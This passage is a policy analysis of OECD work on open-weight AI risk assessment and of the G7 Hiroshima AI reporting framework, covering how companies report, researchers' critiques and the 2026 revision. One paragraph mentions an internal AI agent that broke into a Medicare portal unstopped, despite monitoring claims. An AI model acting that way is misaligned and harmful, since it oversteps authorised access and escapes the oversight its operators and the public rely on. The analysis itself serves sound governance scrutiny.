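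The OECD adds that many benefits depend on having computers, data and skilled staff. Mozilla's survey of developers supports this. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, cited by 27% of respondents.

The primer is more cautious about biological and chemical misuse, treating the risk as speculative and the evidence as inconclusive. It cites one study from 2024 and another from 2025, which can only cover models that existed by mid-2025. By December 2026, anyone could download a model that matched the best closed model of the previous September. Inconclusive evidence about the older models can't show whether the newer ones are dangerous or safe, so a government should not rely on the primer for this question.

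### Marginal risk and the boiling frog

The primer mainly assesses openness by marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing technology already pose. If a fraudster can already get the same help from a search engine, releasing the weights adds little risk. The same reasoning applies to benefits. The OECD also suggests asking whether the benefit can be achieved without releasing the weights, or the risk reduced while still releasing them.

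Closed models come with monitoring and filters, but users can remove any that come with an open-weight model. An assessment of an open-weight release should therefore measure how much more harm people can do with the same capability without these safeguards. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by months, so an assessor who compared only capabilities would nearly always find that a release added nothing new.

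The OECD raises its own objection to marginal risk, the "boiling frog" effect, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so people can come to tolerate a growing total risk.

As an invented example, suppose the risk of serious misuse starts at 100 on some index and each model release raises the current level by 10%. The index reaches 146 after the fourth release, 161 after the fifth and 195 after the seventh. An assessor who compared each model only with its predecessor would find a modest 10% increase every time and approve all seven, even though the risk nearly doubled. An assessor who measured from the original 100 and refused anything above 150 would stop the fifth release.

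Marginal risk is still useful despite this objection. Nobody can recall the first six models, so refusing the seventh would keep the index at 177 rather than return it to 100. Marginal risk correctly measures the effect of that one refusal. But it is a poor guide to whether a government should adopt a policy of approving every small step, a decision that matters most early on, while the increases can still be prevented.

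### The missing threshold

The OECD's remedy is a "more holistic and adaptive risk framework", of which marginal risk would be one part. This is sensible. In the invented example, a holistic assessor would notice that the total had reached 195. But the primer spends only about a sentence on the framework and does not specify which starting point to measure from, who should do the measuring or what level of risk is high enough that developers should withhold weights. The OECD asks "developers and other relevant stakeholders" to consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, although a developer gains from a popular release and other people suffer most of the harm.

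This restraint is defensible, because nobody has a reliable unit for a model's risk and my hypothetical index of 100 would be hard to build.

A threshold written in 2025 would have been based on tests of models that developers have since surpassed. Countries also differ in what they could gain from open weights. A government without a large AI company of its own may see them as its only alternative to renting models from foreign companies. A limit agreed among OECD members would not bind China, whose companies make most of the popular open-weight models, so members could lose the benefits and still face much of the risk. Governments also had to approve the text, as they did with *Steering AI's Future*.

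Those are good reasons not to publish a number, but weaker reasons for leaving out the method. The OECD could have let each government choose its own limit and still recommended a fixed baseline, tests before release by someone other than the developer, and a list of findings that should at least delay a release. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Officials in that debate could have found a list of considerations in the primer, but no way to tell when those considerations were enough to justify a refusal.

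### The 2026 paper for the G7

The OECD returned to the subject in 2026 at the request of France, which held the G7 presidency. *Benefits of AI openness* is a discussion paper on what openness does for economic growth, innovation and national AI industries. It leaves risks to future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*.

Digital Watch reports two main findings: open models achieve about 90% of the performance of closed ones at launch, often at a much lower price, and across 33 countries, more open-source AI activity goes with faster economic growth. The second finding is limited because the OECD measured activity by contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and not by the release or use of model weights. The link with growth may also arise because growing economies employ more programmers.

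The G7's digital ministers cited the primer in a non-binding statement they issued in Paris on 29 May 2026. Like the primer, the G7 (2026) statement treats openness as a spectrum, and it divides models into four tiers. "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the weights, the code and all the training data. "Open Source AI" allows a detailed description in place of data that the developer cannot legally or technically share. "Open Weights AI" requires only the weights and the code to run them, under an open-source licence, and "Weights Available AI" requires the same but allows restrictions on use. The G7's definition of open weights is stricter than the primer's, which covers any foundation model with downloadable weights, whatever its licence.

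The ministers mention dual-use concerns and security vulnerabilities but leave the scoping of risks such as malicious use to "future work". GPAI had approved a list of those risks eleven months earlier.

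## The reporting system for the G7 code of conduct on advanced AI

The G7 had already given the OECD the more practical job of collecting and publishing companies' reports on how they manage AI risks. The job goes back to the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, where leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in response to the spread of generative AI. That December, G7 ministers adopted its main products, including a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems.

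The code lists 11 actions. Developers should identify and reduce risks before release, look for misuse afterwards, publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, disclose their governance policies and secure their systems against outsiders and insiders. They should also label AI-generated content where that is technically feasible, fund safety research, work on problems such as climate change, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The code sets no numerical thresholds. It calls for "robust" security controls, for example, so two companies with very different security could both claim to follow it.

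In March 2024 the G7 committed to monitoring how organisations apply the code and asked the OECD to work out a way to do it. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries from 9 July to 6 September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD launched the finished system on 7 February 2025, the day it published *Steering AI's Future* and three days before the Paris AI Action Summit of 10–11 February.

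### How reporting works

An organisation can report if it is based in an OECD or GPAI member country or in another jurisdiction that adheres to the AI Principles. China doesn't qualify, so Chinese companies, which make most of the popular open-weight models, can't take part. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* that organisations in 13 countries whose governments officially support HAIP, including Indonesia and Nigeria, can't report either. The word "advanced" excludes almost nobody, because the OECD applies its general definition of an AI system, which covers spam filters. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for example, has filed two reports.

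The first version had 39 questions in seven areas: identifying risks, managing them, transparency about AI systems, governance and incidents, labelling AI content, safety research, and wider benefits to society. A few questions needed only a yes or no, with optional space to explain. The rest were open, and organisations could answer at any length. The OECD estimated in *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* that answering all the questions would take three to four hours.

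Some companies probably needed less work to answer the questions. KDDI, a Japanese telecoms operator, gave them to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources "within seconds", and staff then checked the drafts. KDDI offers this as a tip to other reporting organisations in the *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025).

OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not that its answers are true. The OECD publishes each report in full, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* say that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The OECD invites organisations to update their reports every year and may delist any that don't, or whose actions contradict their reports. Since it doesn't verify the reports, it would presumably have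 to learn of such contradictions from the press.

### One question, two answers

The first question in the 2025 version was how the organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks". Microsoft and Anthropic filed their reports on 15 April 2025.

Microsoft answers at length in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). It tracks three capabilities in its most capable models: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, significant help with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously. It may deploy a model with low or medium risk in these areas with appropriate safeguards, but a model with high or critical risk needs further review and mitigation first. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

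Anthropic's report of the same name (2025) answers the question with one sentence directing readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the company's Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers are similar pointers.

Microsoft's answer is useful because its promise to pause is public and people can quote it back to the company. But the answer does not define "significant" help or disclose whether any model has ever been rated high or whether Microsoft has ever paused. Anthropic's answer only refers readers to the current version of a web page, which Anthropic may have rewritten since April 2025, so the report is a poor record of what the company was doing at the time.

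Anthropic has a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy but chose not to copy it into the form, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Microsoft manages risk better.

Even two full answers can be hard to compare. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also uses the labels "High" and "Critical", but for a model's capabilities. OpenAI must have safeguards before it deploys a High model and before it continues developing a Critical one, whereas Microsoft treats both levels the same in its answer. All three companies answered only "yes" when asked whether they use incident reports, including those from other organisations, to identify risks.

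### Who has reported

Publications about the system give four different totals for the number of organisations that had reported in 2025, and the OECD's list of reports shows that each was right at some point. Nineteen organisations had reported by 23 April. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, became the 20th on 28 May. Hitachi, Amazon and two others brought the total to 24 by 18 November, and the Indian company Infosys became the 25th on 29 December. The OECD itself confuses these totals on its web page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where it states that its September 2025 paper analysed 25 reports, although only 20 existed at the time.

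The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which is a good turnout for a voluntary scheme. But as of 30 November 2026, Meta, xAI, Apple, Nvidia and IBM had never reported. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had pledged to report but had not done so either.

### What researchers found in the reports

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, its own analysis of the first 20 reports. Developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. Larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few used watermarks, cryptographic signatures or other technical ways of showing where content came from. Some larger firms were testing these,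 according to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

The finding about watermarks is probably the most reliable, because companies have little reason to hide a tool they have. The finding about large firms is less certain, because they have more staff to write reports and more documents to cite. The analysis may partly have measured how well they describe their methods. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributes some of the wide variation between reports to the unstructured form and notes how often companies cited EU law as an influence on their governance.

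Bogen and colleagues' study, which the Brookings Institution published in January 2026, is more critical. They read all 24 reports then available, ran a survey that drew 110 responses, and interviewed people who had designed the system, staff of large AI developers and users, and civil society representatives. Nine of the reporting organisations were Japanese and seven were American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The reports ranged from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60, and the study's appendix lists Anthropic's at 10.

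Their main complaint is that the reports describe different things. Thirteen covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on a model. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that put AI systems to use. A reader comparing how telecoms companies test their chatbots, for example, would often find that one report describes a company policy while another describes a specific product.

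The companies' reports contained little hard evidence. Companies described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which amounted to "Does your organization do X?" Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under intense scrutiny, which had the most to tell, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones and relied on documents they had published elsewhere.

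Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that worked on the system's design filed a report. They more likely saw too little benefit in filing than lacked knowledge of the questions, which they knew better than anyone. Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large customers give weight to good reports when they award contracts or funding, which suggests that the benefit is currently small.

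The survey is the weakest part of the study. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and the largest group of respondents was other researchers. About half of respondents had heard of the reporting system but did not know it in detail, and awareness in the wider industry is presumably lower. The survey also included a question on the most important thing to know about the system, whether reporting had led organisations to change their internal policies, but the study gives no figures for the answers. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and are donors to Brookings, though the findings are not flattering to large companies.

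Some weaker evidence suggests that reporting has internal benefits. For the working paper *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), Ema and colleagues interviewed 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations. Many said that preparing the report was as valuable as the report itself, because legal, technical and management staff had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what. That is plausible, but the companies were assessing a process they had chosen to join.

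### The dispute over ranking

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, the same researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports. Several participants strongly objected. According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, the researchers' post on the OECD's blog, the objectors argued that simple rankings could distort incentives, discourage organisations from reporting and turn the exercise into a performance. A company that admitted to a gap would score lower than one that kept quiet about it. The researchers seem to have been persuaded. In their handbook, published that November, they tell companies that readers value phrases such as "not yet implemented" as a sign of honesty.

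The objection is a good argument against a single league table. A school, a two-person consultancy and OpenAI answer the same questions, and no sensible score could cover all three. Scorers would also be tempted to reward length, which would favor Microsoft, whose report is 50 pages longer than Anthropic's. Since reporting is voluntary, a company that expected a bad score could choose not to report.

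But the argument assumes that the unscored reports are candid. Bogen and colleagues' findings suggest that many are not, at least about which practices are in place and which are only planned. If nobody scores or audits the reports, readers can't tell whether a company has good practices or just describes them well. This is unfair to careful companies, which get no credit for work that a rival can claim without doing it.

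In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote in its report that it evaluated advanced AI agents in real time, using monitoring that would "track and enforce safe behavior". Fourteen months later, nobody stopped the agent that broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's statement may well have been true of the agents it offered to customers, but the report did not specify whether the monitoring covered internal agents like that one, and no outsider was in a position to ask.

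Auditing avoids most of the objections made in Tokyo, because an auditor can confirm that a company does what it claims without comparing it with others. Companies that admit to gaps would have nothing to fear from that. The main difficulty is cost. Ema and colleagues count the absence of formal audits among the system's attractions for small firms, and a company with eight employees will not pay for one. Bogen and colleagues propose that organisations disclose whether anyone has independently audited any part of their report, and if so, who did it, when, and what they found. This would add no expense for a small firm, which could answer "no". The same answer from Google would be informative.

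### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised version of the reporting system on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It wanted more small firms and more deployers to take part. Microsoft, one of the companies that answer the questions, belonged to the informal task force that developed the new version, according to IT Brief Australia.

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39. The reduction is smaller than it looks because the questions come with over 40 lettered follow-ups, though many can be answered by ticking boxes. Several new questions concern AI agents. For instance, organisations can indicate whether they restrict the tools an agent may use, log its actions or let a person interrupt it. The OECD added these questions three weeks before the Medicare break-in.

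The new form meets some of Bogen and colleagues' recommendations:

| Recommendation | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Separate guidance for developers and deployers | Met: labels show which questions suit which role |
| A mix of structured and open questions | Met |
| More detail on who makes decisions about risk | Mostly met: covers decision authority and the board, but not whether safety teams are independent of product teams |
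| Quantitative measures | Partly met: organisations can name the metrics they use but need not give results |
| Answers in the form itself, not behind links | Partly met: tick boxes help, but several questions still call for links |
| A clear line between current practice and plans | Met only in a few places, such as the question on controls for agents |
| Filters for comparing reports by role or size | Not met: readers can filter by keyword, country and period |
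| A stated audience for each report | Not met |
| Disclosure of independent audits | Not met |

The OECD has mostly adopted the changes that make reports easier to write and compare, but not the one that would make them more credible. Under the new form, Microsoft and Anthropic could both tick a box to show that they have thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so readers would see what they have in common more easily than from a one-sentence pointer. The companies would also have to explain how they set the thresholds, but a vague answer would still pass the OECD's checks. By contrast, six US companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

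More than 50 organisations pledged to report under version 2.0, and the OECD named 55 of them at the launch. By 30 November 2026, only about 20 of the 55 had reported. Amazon had pledged but had not reported. It had also pledged in February 2025 to report in the first round, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, and filed that report on 31 October, more than six months after the deadline.

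Others reported without appearing on the list of pledges, and the total for 2026 had reached 35 reports. Sixteen came from organisations that had also reported in 2025, assuming that an unnamed American entry belongs to Google, whose 2025 entry is also unnamed. Nine of the 25 original participants had not reported again. Ten of the 19 newcomers were French, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro. France's G7 presidency and the launch in Paris probably help explain this number. The most prominent developer among the newcomers is Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models.

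The OECD has therefore attracted a wider range of organisations. It has made less progress with the companies the G7 wrote the code for, since none of the large American developers that stayed out in 2025 had joined by the end of November 2026.
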